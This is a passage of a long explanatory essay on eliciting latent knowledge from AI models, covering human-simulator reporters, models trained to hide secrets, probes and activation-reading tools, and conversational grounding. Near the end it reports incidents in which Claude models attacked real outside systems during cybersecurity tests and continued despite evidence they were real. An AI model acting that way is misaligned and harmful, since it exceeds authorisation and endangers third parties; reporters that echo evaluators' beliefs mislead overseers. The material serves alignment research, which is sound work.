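The owner receives the same pixels but treats the trace as noise, equally likely with a real cat and with a recording, so it cancels out of the owner's calculation. HumanAnswer is "yes, almost certainly", while IntendedAnswer is "probably not, the camera seems to be showing a recording". In most other situations, the two functions agree about whether the cat is in the room:

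| What happens | What the camera shows | HumanAnswer | IntendedAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps on the rug | Cat on the rug | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour takes the cat home | Neighbour carrying the cat away | No | No |
| Someone plays a recording clumsily | Cat on the rug, edge of a screen | No | No |
| Someone plays a recording well | Cat on the rug, faint trace | Yes | No |

IntendedAnswer can be wrong too. When a real scene happens to leave the trace, the machine will report that the cat is probably absent although it is there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest answers, which give whatever is most probable in the machine's own model. A machine that had never learned about the trace would honestly say that the cat was there. ELK requires only honesty,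 because no training method can make a machine report what it has not learned.

The choice between the two functions matters more if the machine also acts. If it chose plans based on a human simulator's answers, it could succeed by playing a good recording, just as a machine with the goal "the camera shows a cat" could succeed by holding a photograph of a cat in front of the camera.

### Why correct training answers are not enough

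The obvious training method is to have people label situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter generalises to harder ones. In the table, people can label everything correctly except the well-played recording. Both functions fit those labels perfectly, so the training error does not favour either one.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If one of a thousand training videos is a recording that fooled the person who labelled it, a human simulator reproduces the wrong label, while a direct translator is penalised for contradicting it. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the machine can learn to predict, every machine that performs optimally under that training objective in all circumstances gives the evaluator's answers. They call such a machine an evaluation simulator,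 because the evaluator need not be a person.

Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any of the machines that perform equally well in training, it may still produce an evaluation simulator. Real training methods do favor some machines, for instance those that compute simpler functions, and the theorem does not establish whether this makes an evaluation simulator more or less likely. They also assume that people and the machine use the same variables, which sets aside the problem of finding c. Their result therefore shows that ELK would be difficult even without an ontology mismatch.

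Better labels would help up to a point. A friend of the owner could secretly play recordings to the camera and label the videos "no cat". HumanAnswer would get these wrong, so training would no longer favour it. But the new labels would also fit another bad reporter that works out what a very careful person would conclude after checking for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss a trick that depends on something no person understands. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend what people understand, but say this might take far more computation than training the machine did. They also consider having people adopt the model that predicts best. That model might contain no cats, and people would then have to look for c again.

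### Whether HumanAnswer is simpler

When the training answers do not decide between two functions, the outcome depends on what else training favours. The argument for expecting a human simulator has five steps:

1. Among functions that fit the training answers equally well, training tends to find the simplest.
2. Both functions use Answer, and the machine already has W′ because it needs W′ to predict the video. Neither of these makes a difference to the comparison.
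3. IntendedAnswer also requires c, while HumanAnswer requires the person's model instead, mainly P and O.
4. The person's model has a fixed size, but c may become more complicated as the machine's model grows.
5. For a sufficiently advanced machine, HumanAnswer is therefore simpler, and training will find it.

Step 1 has some support. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. But what is simple for a network depends on what it already represents, so a function with a short description could still be hard to learn. Harris and colleagues also discuss experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's faulty labels and avoided some but not all of the errors. Training therefore does not always lead a model to copy whoever labelled the data.

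Step 2 is less clear for language models. A model trained on human writing has to predict what people would say, so it may already contain much of P and O, and HumanAnswer would then require adding very little to the model. But the model also learns human concepts from the same writing, which should reduce how much must be added for c. I don't know which effect is larger.

The weakest part is probably step 4, because c may be simple after all. To answer a question about the cat, a direct translator needs only the part of c that concerns cats and rooms. A human simulator needs much of the person's model even for this one question, since a person might treat almost anything in the video as evidence. W′ and c together also imply most of W, including which states it contains and roughly how likely they are. So describing c might also be a compact way to describe the person's model.

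The reply is that people arrived at W by looking for simple explanations of what they observe, so a direct description of W is probably short, and nothing similar keeps c short. Christiano and colleagues imagine a machine that represents the world at ever lower levels of physics, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. Each new level makes the translation back to human concepts longer, but a human simulator would stay the same length because it needs only the predicted video. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. As far as I know, nobody has measured the two lengths in a real network, so the argument shows that a human simulator is possible but not that it is likely.

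Developers could also favour reporters that use less computation. The machine has already inferred that the video is a recording, so a direct translator may be able to look this up, while a human simulator has to work out what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising than penalising complexity. It fails if imitating a person's inference takes less computation than translating from an enormous model.

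One refinement is to penalise reporters that use the late stages of the machine's computation, because a human simulator seems to need the finished video, which comes last. This can fail if somebody has already set up a flawless recording but has not yet decided whether to let the cat out. The owner will believe the cat is there either way, so a reporter that answers as early as possible could say "yes" before the cat's real location is determined.

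### Consistency, continuity and more sensors

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for better training methods. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples the center had listed. The center then presented new counterexamples to the winning approaches, so none of them solved the problem.

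One approach was to require continuity, meaning that a small change in the world should not change the answers much. Suppose a camera takes one frame a minute, and someone slides a screen showing a recording in front of it. If this takes two minutes, a frame will show the screen partway across. If it takes 30 seconds, it can happen entirely between two frames. The cat is gone in both cases, and a direct translator answers "no" when asked whether it is still there. A human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" as soon as the screen moves fast enough to avoid being seen. A penalty for abrupt changes would therefore count against the human simulator.

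A small change is hard to define. Researchers can measure how much the machine's internal activity changes, but this need not match how much the world changes. If the machine stored its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the activity, but the sentence would describe a very different world. A direct translator would then have to be very discontinuous. The Alignment Research Center had not found a version of the condition that avoids this problem.

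Checking answers for consistency across many situations has a similar weakness. A person who compares the answers for two nearly identical videos may notice that the machine reports tampering only when the tampering is visible. This would expose a naive human simulator. But training could produce a reporter that works out which set of answers would look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect such a strategy always exists, though they consider their argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check could greatly reduce the computation that honest answers require.

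Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more with the machine's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a real cat and a perfect recording of one. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. When the owner would be 99.8% sure of a cat, the reporter would say "yes" 99.8% of the time and "no" otherwise, so its answers would vary without telling the owner anything about the cat.

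The most practical suggestion is to collect better observations. A second camera, an infrared sensor or a phone call to a neighbour would make a simple recording much less convincing. They would also make HumanAnswer harder to compute, because the machine would have to work out what a person would conclude from all this evidence. AI assistants might design cleverer sensors, but the owner may have to ask the assistants what the readings mean, which raises the same problem again. The approach also works only if building sensors remains easier than fooling them. It would also be strange to need more and more equipment to learn something the machine already represents.

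All these counterexamples come from a demanding method, in which a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible machine for which it would produce the wrong reporter, even if real machines are rarely like that. The prize results therefore show that no proposal came with a guarantee, but they give little evidence about how often the proposals would fail in practice. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

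### When a translation makes the answers true

A direct translator is the good outcome in the argument so far, but a translator can also go wrong. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word in a set of sentences, which makes each sentence true or false. Training a translator amounts to searching for an interpretation of the machine's internal activity that makes the people's answers true. Many interpretations may do this, but only one is intended.

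For example, the translation could match the owner's phrase "the cat is in the room" to the part of the machine's model that represents "the camera shows a cat and no sign of tampering that a person would notice". Every training answer would be true under this translation. But if someone played a convincing recording, the translator would report the state of that part correctly and still tell the owner that the cat is in the room, even if it isn't. The error would come from matching the phrase to the wrong part of the model.

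Someone who translates between two human languages gets feedback from speakers of both, but a translator between a person and a machine gets feedback only from the person, since the machine cannot flag a mistranslation. This is more worrying because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. A translator with enough freedom to construct its interpretation as it goes along can make almost anything a person says come out true.

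More training examples and a preference for simple translations would rule out many strange translations, but not obviously the one in the cat example, because a machine can represent what a person would see fairly simply. A possible remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who examine the network's internal workings, and to trace each of the machine's concepts from when it first appears in training. The reporter would then have to use information about what the machine's internal parts do, but it would still reproduce the experts' systematic mistakes.

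### Finding the truth without human labels

A full test of this would need a model that has inferred something people could not infer from the same evidence. People who don't know what the model inferred would supply the training answers, and the researchers would need some way to learn the truth afterwards. Ideally, the model's concepts would also differ from people's. Existing experiments meet some of these conditions.

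*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human answers. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict well from one another. On a task where pretrained models do much better than people, the paper reports 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct labels. People reached only 60%, so training on their answers would have left much of the model's ability unused. But the method cannot find a concept that is not prominent in the model. For example, when the researchers decided that the better poems were those that mentioned the sun, it could not discover this preference.

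Another concept may also be more prominent than truth in a model's activity. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with several methods, including one that trains a probe without labels. The model processes each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe is then trained to find a direction in the model's activity that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. Both the truth of a claim and whether a particular person believes it have this property.

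The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods worse at picking the right solution. Most methods also sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. No method was reliable across all the tests, and that includes training on easy labelled questions in the hope that the model would generalise to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

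This is the closest experimental counterpart to the worry about human simulators, and it shows that consistency alone does not identify the truth. It still differs considerably from the original problem. The character's opinion was stated in the prompt and so was easy to find, whereas a human simulator has to infer what people would believe. The models were also small and old, and had no information about the maths problems that the researchers lacked.

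Harris and colleagues kept the faulty feedback but described it to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and rewarded it even when it agreed with a wrong answer. The size of this reward varied, and a label in the prompt indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they gave the model a label not used in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. The model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. However, three of the nine training runs failed. One-digit addition is also easy to check, so the model already had the knowledge it needed.

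The Alignment Research Center had considered a related idea in the prize: training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. It objected that the model might learn how each evaluator's labels were produced, and then behave badly for an evaluator who could never have produced any. The successful runs are encouraging on this point, but reaching "an evaluator who can detect every recording" would require much more extrapolation than reaching one who cannot be talked into accepting 3 + 4 = 8.

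### Models that do not say what they represent

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to find the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. There is no reason to expect this to work on a human simulator, which would continue the reply with whatever a person would believe.

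Censorship provides a less artificial case. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to judge its own answers was a strong way to detect false ones. Further training for honesty improved on this for one of the two models named, but not for the other. The researchers, unlike the cat's owner, knew the facts that their models were withholding, so they could tell which answers were false.

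A model can also fail to report something that nobody trained it to hide. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the swap, so every model registered the change. Almost none reported that someone had tampered with the answer. Models that mentioned the odd word explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. A reader who saw only the text might give the same kind of innocent explanation, though the experiment does not show that the models were imitating such a reader.

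### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can train a second model to read the first model's activity instead of asking the first model directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that receive another model's internal activity and answer any question about it in ordinary language. The oracles could answer kinds of questions substantially different from those in their training, but they have two weaknesses that would matter to the cat's owner. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that they often answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, which are particular concepts that an oracle does not report even though the activity may contain them. If an oracle did not mention a recording, that would therefore be weak evidence that the machine had not detected one.

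Researchers train such oracles on questions whose answers they know, so an oracle may have to generalise from easy questions just as a reporter does. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by using no questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activity vector h in words, z, and another to reconstruct the vector from the words alone. Training minimises the average of

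‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activity.

The descriptions also led to discoveries that the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another test, the descriptions showed that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted it back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

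The design is very similar to the most common version of one prize-winning idea for ELK, in which a second AI has to guess the predictor's activity from the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter and the second AI could develop a private code in which, for example, the choice between two synonyms carries information unrelated to their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires the text to be readable or to mean what it seems to mean. They keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from that starting point.

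The descriptions usually get the general theme right but often contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce that rate. They also tested whether the descriptions reveal latent knowledge or expose an answer that the model has silently made up. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but on some tests it got worse with long training. This fits the idea that better reconstruction eventually stops depending on better explanations, though other causes are possible.

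Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to detect when Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They could not check these beliefs directly, but they found that descriptions indicating this belief were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it requires knowing which situations are tests. The owner would need a similar collection of known recordings, which might not include the trick that matters most.

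### Training a model to answer questions about itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) starts from questions whose answers researchers can check. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, called the observer, which answers questions about the assistant that users normally talk to. The observer shares the assistant's weights and internal activity. For some training questions, the observer predicted what the assistant would do next, and the researchers compared the prediction with several actual replies. For others, they gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer had to infer the instruction from the reply.

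The tests covered assistant behaviour that was absent from the observer's training, such as flattery, cheating on programming tasks and false claims to have run code. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random example with the behaviour as more suspicious than a random example without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
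| More capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to its access to the assistant's internal activity. Two larger outside models with the same training as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This comparison is hard to interpret because the outside model in the table scored 0.828 without that training, so outside models evidently differ widely. Rewarding the observer for accuracy in a separate role also helped, since applying the same training directly to the assistant gave a lower score of 0.877.

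The observer shows that accuracy on checkable questions can carry over to questions about behaviour that a model does not disclose. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly trains a second persona inside the model to reveal information held by the first. But both concern what a model did or would do, which researchers can check by running the model again. The owner cannot find out whether there is a cat by running the machine again. An observer could correctly predict that the machine will answer "yes" and still leave open whether the machine's internal model contains a recording.

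*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an older experiment that is closer to the structure of ELK. In 2023, Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes only on prompts without Bob, where the models' answers were right. The probes could then recover the correct answers from the models' activity when Bob was present and the output was wrong. As in the cat example, the probes learned from easy cases and had to work where the usual answers were false. But the models had learned the correct answers in human terms before the researchers taught them the errors, so the probes did not have to translate between different concepts.

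## Common ground and explanation in conversation

A truthful answer can still leave the owner with a false belief. Suppose the owner types "Is she still there?", meaning the cat on the rug, and the machine takes "there" to mean the living room. The cat has moved behind the sofa, so the machine answers "yes", and the owner goes on believing that the cat is on the rug. The answer failed because the owner and the machine interpreted the question differently and neither detected this, even though the correspondence c was fine and the machine reported its own model correctly.

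### How people keep common ground

Common ground is what both parties to a conversation take to be known and accepted between them. The owner and a neighbour may both know that the cat is ill, but this is not common ground until each also takes the other to know it.

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call adding to common ground "grounding". The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then Barbara answers "no". Alan had spoken a complete question, but he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood it. She had apparently heard the last phrase without understanding it, and she showed him where the problem was by repeating only that phrase.

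People look for positive evidence of understanding rather than simply assuming it from silence. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a reply that fits. If every acceptance had to be put into words, and those words needed accepting too, no exchange could end. A fitting reply avoids this regress because it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time. It is not conclusive evidence, since "yes" fits the owner's question both when "there" means the rug and when it means the room.

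People in conversation try to reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes", so how much evidence of understanding they want depends on what they are doing. Callers to directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but people don't do this with gossip. People also try to keep their joint effort low, not just their own. A speaker who is unsure of a name may say it with a questioning tone and let the listener correct it, because that takes less work overall than finding a perfect description alone.

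The effort needed to establish common ground depends on the medium. People who talk face to face share their surroundings, see where the other is looking and can interrupt. People who type to each other have none of this, although they can reread what they wrote. Clark and Brennan point out that when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, as in letters and email, people try to do more in each turn. There is therefore some reason for a machine that communicates by text to give a fuller answer instead of asking a question, which would make the owner look at the phone again. This means the number of questions a machine asks is only a rough measure of how well it keeps common ground.

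### How often language models ask, check and repair

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), an early study, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate one side of conversations between people. The models produced fewer follow-up questions, acknowledgements and requests for clarification than the people had, and rarely produced them at the same points in the conversation.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of real conversations with OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, and a third, MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones on a sample of 30 conversations. The table gives shares of the user's or the assistant's turns.

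| What happens in the turn | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models clarify a third as often as people. They compared the models with the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns. In MultiWOZ, the people who played the assistant clarified in only 2% of turns, the same rate as the models, yet their users rarely had to correct them. A shortage of clarifying questions therefore cannot be the whole reason users correct models so often. MultiWOZ also covers narrow tasks, such as booking a hotel, which leave less room for misunderstanding.

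The difference in follow-up questions is harder to attribute to the assistant's role. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also very often acknowledged requests with phrases such as "I understand", which could mislead users into thinking the model had understood them.

Failures of grounding tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of conversations showed a sign of failed grounding in the first turn, but after one such turn the probability of another was 30%. The corresponding figures for Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, although a difficult request could also cause both the early and the later ones.

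RIFTS is a test built from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A model has to ask a question when the message calls for one and refrain when it does not. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that called for one. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% with the help of a second model, which added an instruction to ask when it predicted trouble in the conversation from the opening message.

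That improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had selected the test messages with the same kind of predictor. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but a list of common causes may be all the user wants. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models ask for clarification. The study is more useful for showing that a model can follow instructions very well and still hardly ever check what they mean.

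### The same words with different interpretations

People ask for clarification only if they notice that something is unclear. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person who asks imagines bold shapes and less text, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. They have plenty of common ground, since both have the same information about the poster, its audience and the request, but they interpret "appealing" differently.

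People usually try to correct a misunderstanding with another prompt, such as "make it less childish". The system may then remove the cartoons but keep all the text, because the prompt addresses the result and still leaves the interpretation to guesswork. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that systems show their interpretation as a list of relevant attributes, preferred values, constraints and priorities, so that the person can change it directly.

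Suppose the owner asks for an alert when the cat "does something unusual". The owner means signs of illness, such as hiding for hours, but the machine counts anything rare in its recordings as unusual, so it sends an alert when the cat is on the windowsill in the afternoon. If the owner asks for fewer alerts, the machine may only raise its threshold for rarity. And if a sick cat hides every day, hiding will soon stop counting as unusual. An owner who could see that the machine was measuring rarity would replace that criterion with signs of illness.

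*Alignment Games* offers a framework and worked examples but no experiment, so it is unclear how much such displays would help. The displays would also have to show the interpretation that actually drives the machine's behaviour, and Subramonyam and colleagues do not assume that they do. If the owner had no word for the machine's criterion, the two sides would need a new one, like the words Hewitt and colleagues added to Gemma.

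### When talk lowers agreement

Conversation should bring two models of a domain closer together, because each side can report what the other has not seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tested this in simulated homes with a robot and a humanoid, each controlled by a language model. The two started in different rooms, kept separate records of what they had seen, and had to complete household tasks together. Only the humanoid could do certain things, such as clean or fill objects.

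Let V₀ and V₁ be the sets of things that the two agents have seen. Each agent's belief set, B₀ or B₁, also includes everything its partner has mentioned to it. The researchers measured

overlap in observations = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

overlap in beliefs = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|.

The contribution of talk is the overlap in beliefs minus the overlap in what the two have seen. For example, if the robot has seen the cat, the sofa and the rug, and the humanoid has seen the sofa, the rug and the food bowl, they have both seen two of the four things, an overlap of 0.5. If the robot mentions the cat, the humanoid adds it to its beliefs and the overlap in beliefs is 0.75. If the robot instead mentions a toy mouse that neither has seen, only the humanoid adds it to its beliefs, and the overlap is 0.4, lower than with no message.

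The agents could either send no messages, send messages that each used up a turn, or send messages for free. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Measure | Silent | Messages cost a turn | Messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose the same action on the same object | 94% | 1.5% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| Overlap in observations | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
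| Overlap in beliefs | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of talk | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Contribution without things neither had seen | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated work between the agents, but they completed fewer tasks. Two other models showed the same pattern, with the completion rate falling by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. When sending a message used up a turn, 66% of the references were to things neither agent had seen. Without these references, talking would have brought the agents' belief sets closer together, so the researchers blame the invented content rather than communication itself.

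One episode shows how such content spreads. The agents had to collect several objects, starting with an electric kettle. The robot immediately reported that it had moved the kettle to the entryway. The humanoid, which had just failed to find a kettle, confirmed that this part of the task was complete. When the robot then said it did not know where the kettle was, the humanoid corrected it, insisting that the kettle was already in the entryway. Many messages later, the humanoid reported that it was placing the kettle on a dining chair. Neither agent had ever moved a kettle. They completed none of the task, although silent agents had completed 83% of it. The agents exchanged confirmations and corrections, the usual signs of grounding, but neither had checked anything before sending them.

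The negative contribution of talk partly depends on how the researchers counted beliefs. They added an invented object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. If the robot also believed in its toy mouse, the overlap in the example would rise to 3/5, higher than before the message, because the two agents would share a mistake. This seems closer to what happened in the kettle episode. Some of the unseen objects were ones that the task mentioned and the agents expected to find, so "invented" is too strong a word for them. Neither point affects the drop in completed tasks.

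Free messages did not help, because the agents sent more than three times as many messages and often repeated nearly the same status report. Duplicated work may also be less harmful than it looks, since a second agent can succeed at a job where the first fails.

Both parties in this study were machines with old models. A person in the house would probably have looked for the kettle before confirming anything. The owner at work is less able to check, because the machine may be the only source of information about what the camera does not show.

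### Coordination without understanding

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a conversation can lead to the right result even when the parties misunderstand each other, although people usually take such a result as a sign of understanding. The paper uses a game in which a sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and a receiver in a separate room hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both then receive the same reward, but neither sees what the other saw or did. The agents are simple simulated learners that take turns in the two roles and start without any agreed signals.

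Suppose the rule is to close the switch on red and open it on green. Alice sends "ba" when she sees red, and Bob closes the switch when he hears it. Bob sends "ba" when he sees green, and Alice opens the switch when she hears it. They earn the full reward every time, so neither has any reason to change. But if Alice heard the "ba" she sends for red, she would open the switch instead of closing it.

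After 10,000 rounds, every simulated pair coordinated perfectly. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, however, the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same signal only 49% of the time. When a third agent joined, this misunderstanding reduced the average reward from 1.00 to 0.62 over the first 100 rounds, and after another 10,000 rounds the reward had recovered only to 0.80. The newcomer would have to close the switch when Alice said "ba" and open it when Bob did, but these agents learn only one response to each signal, whoever sends it.

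When three agents all played with one another from the start, the receiver acted as the sender would have 98% of the time, and a fourth agent could join without causing lasting problems. Three agents were not enough if two of them never played together, so a third agent helps only when all of them have to understand one another.

People would probably cope better, because they can ask what a speaker means and learn that two speakers use a word differently. But the basic problem can also arise with ordinary words. The owner may use "asleep" for a cat with its eyes closed, while the machine uses it for a cat that has not moved for ten minutes. Both descriptions usually fit the same cat, so months of satisfactory answers would not reveal the difference. It would appear when the cat sat still at the window watching a bird, or when a pet sitter asked the machine whether it was safe to vacuum.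 Deliberately testing such unusual cases checks understanding better than counting successes does.

### A false premise that both sides accepted

Common ground can also be false. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. According to the company's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the mistake at the time.

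The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic has examined in depth.

| Model | What the staff believed | What the model said it believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The test was a closed simulation | Everything it reached was part of a simulation | It had reached real systems |
| Internal research model | The test was a closed simulation | It was in a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It had reached real systems belonging to outsiders |
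| Claude Opus 4.7 | The test was a closed simulation | Its target was a real company that belonged to the exercise | The company was real and had no part in the exercise |

Unlike the others, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was real, but it was wrong about whether it had permission to attack. The real company had the same name as the fictional target, and the prompt did not specify which systems the model could attack. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

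The third column of the table records statements, which may not reflect beliefs. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The new evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% that way. Readings of its internal activity sometimes suggested that it represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, but Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive.

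Mythos 5 also acted as if it did not matter much whether the system was real. At one point in the run, stronger evidence that it was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It abandoned its original approach only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. The false premise therefore helps explain how the incidents began, but not why the models continued despite growing evidence, which Anthropic attributes to biased reasoning and recklessness.

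The tests also gave the models little opportunity for repair. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and humans sent no messages after the initial instructions. The staff had told the models something about the environment and never checked whether it still matched what the models were seeing. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its assigned target had shut down. This result matters because the model's decision to stop in the real incident may have been luck. In replays from the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

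Timing mattered too. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% after the model had taken three more turns. A machine can stop acting on a statement that is still in the conversation, even one it has accepted.

### Explanation as a correction

People also need to repair common ground when a machine does something that looks wrong to them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observed that planning systems had mostly justified their plans using their own models, which helps only a person who already shares those models. They proposed that an explanation should correct the person's model just enough for the plan to make sense.

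Let M_R be the robot's model of a planning problem and M_H the model that the person ascribes to the robot. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. Unlike W and W′, these models therefore include what the robot is trying to achieve. Write cost(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and best(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

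cost(π, M_R) = best(M_R), but cost(π, M_H) > best(M_H).

An explanation is a set of corrections to M_H, each of which agrees with M_R. It is complete if the corrected model M̂ satisfies

cost(π, M̂) = best(M̂).

The smallest complete set of corrections is called a minimally complete explanation. A computer can search for it by starting with M_H, trying corrections, and checking each time whether the robot's plan is now the best one.

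Suppose a robot carries a parcel through an office building with three possible routes, through a short corridor (20 metres), a courtyard (35 metres) or a long corridor (50 metres). A cabinet blocks the short corridor, and the courtyard has steps that the robot cannot climb, so it takes the long corridor. A person watching wrongly believes that the short corridor is clear and the courtyard door is locked, and does not know about the steps. The table shows how the person's model changes as corrections accumulate.

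| Latest correction | Best route in the person's model | Extra length of the robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | Short corridor, 20 m | 30 m |
| A cabinet blocks the short corridor | Long corridor, 50 m | 0 m |
| The courtyard door is open | Courtyard, 35 m | 15 m |
| The courtyard has steps | Long corridor, 50 m | 0 m |

The minimally complete explanation is the one fact about the cabinet. The two models still differ about the courtyard, but the person does not need to know this to see why the robot chose the long corridor. But if the person later finds the courtyard door open, the robot's choice looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Here the shortest monotonic explanation consists of the facts about the cabinet and the steps.

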